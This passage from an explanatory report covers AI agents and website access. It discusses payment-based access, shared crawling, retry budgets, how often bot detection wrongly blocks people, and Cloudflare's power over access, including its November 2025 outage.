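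Transaction counts for the x402 payment system are weak evidence that agents pay to access websites. Use of the system rose sharply in October 2025, mainly because speculators used it to obtain a new cryptocurrency called PING. A program can also pay another program with the same owner, which raises the count even though nothing is bought. Better measures would be how much independent website owners earn from agents' requests and how many requests agents drop when the price rises.

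Charging for every page would be a bad choice for most shops, which want people to look at their goods. A shop could instead make the first few pages free, or charge only for searches beyond a normal number. But a free allowance brings back the problem that agents are easy to copy, since an owner with 91 agents can claim it 91 times.

### Restraint by developers

Agent developers can often reduce traffic more cheaply than websites can. Some already do so by reusing a stored page for several customers, though this helps little with pages that are rarely requested or information that changes quickly.

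Vendors could also share the work of crawling. If ten companies each fetch a site's 100,000 pages once a week, the site receives a million requests a week. One shared crawl would need only 100,000. The nonprofit Common Crawl has long published copies of web pages that anyone can use, and Wikimedia offers its articles in bulk so that companies don't have to crawl them page by page. But AI companies compete to have the newest information, so each has a reason to keep crawling on its own.

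Google's handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes a retry budget, in which a client stops retrying when retries exceed 10% of its requests. With 900 new requests per second, this limits the total to about 990, which a server with a capacity of 1,000 can handle. Random delays keep the retries from arriving all at once.

Vendors need to limit the total rate at which all copies of their agents send requests to each website, because a million copies can overload a site even if each one is slow. A well-designed crawler limits its total rate in the same way when it runs on many machines. Vendors also need to base this limit on how much traffic the site can handle, which a small shop could publish in a file or state in its error messages.

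Vendors are most likely to adopt the measures that save them money, such as storing pages and avoiding pointless retries. But waiting for a busy website delays the vendor's customer and mostly benefits other people, so a vendor that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. Agreed rules would help, but they have received less attention than identity. The IETF (2026) agenda for a meeting on 22 July gave 40 minutes each to signed and anonymous identities, and 15 minutes, "as time permits", to good practice for crawlers.

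### People shut out, and who controls access

Every method of separating bots from people sometimes blocks people. According to Mozilla, people who use a VPN or a browser with strong privacy protection usually face repeated puzzles, demands to register and pages that don't load. The browser withholds the details that sites use to recognise ordinary visitors, so stronger protection makes the user look more like a bot.

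Reliable figures on how often sites mistake people for bots and block them are hard to find. Pogled.info, a Bulgarian news site, puts the share of real people blocked this way at 7% to 15%, but it gives no source, so the figure can't be used as a measurement. Site owners often don't know the rate because people who are blocked rarely have a way to report the mistake, and they look like bots in the site's records.

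Khattak and colleagues (2016) found that 3.67% of the 1,000 most popular websites blocked users of Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses, or gave them worse service. Searles and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to tell people from bots. On puzzles with distorted text, people were right 50% to 84% of the time, depending on the type of puzzle, while programs in earlier research had reached 99.8%. These figures don't measure how many people are shut out, because a wrong answer usually leads to another puzzle, but they show that such puzzles can be harder for people than for bots.

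Even a low error rate would affect many people. Cloudflare serves 7.6 billion challenges a day, so if one in 1,000 wrongly stopped a person, there would be 7.6 million such errors a day.

Small websites rarely build these defences, so the companies that build them have a lot of power. Weiss and colleagues state that more than 20% of the web uses Cloudflare's network, including 36% of the most-visited websites. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has blocked AI training crawlers by default on domains new to its network. Owners can change the setting, but many don't, so Cloudflare's choice of default affects every AI developer's access. Nearly 80% of leading AI companies are also Cloudflare customers, so it sells services to both sides of a market whose rules it helps to set.

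Cloudflare replies that its tools give control to website owners, who previously had little say in how AI companies used their pages. This is partly right, because an owner facing thousands of addresses has few practical alternatives. For identity systems, Cloudflare wants many independent issuers and no single gatekeeper. Its proposed test is whether anyone can build their own device and browser, use any operating system, and still access the web. If only approved manufacturers' devices could pass, it thinks the work should stop. But Cloudflare admits that it doesn't yet fully know how to build such an open system.

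Relying on one intermediary also creates a risk to availability. On 18 November 2025, a change to a database at Cloudflare doubled the size of a file that the company's bot-management system used to recognise automated traffic. The file exceeded a limit in the software, which crashed on machines across the network. Many websites, including X and ChatGPT, were unavailable or returned errors for several hours. Cloudflare found that no attack had caused the outage.
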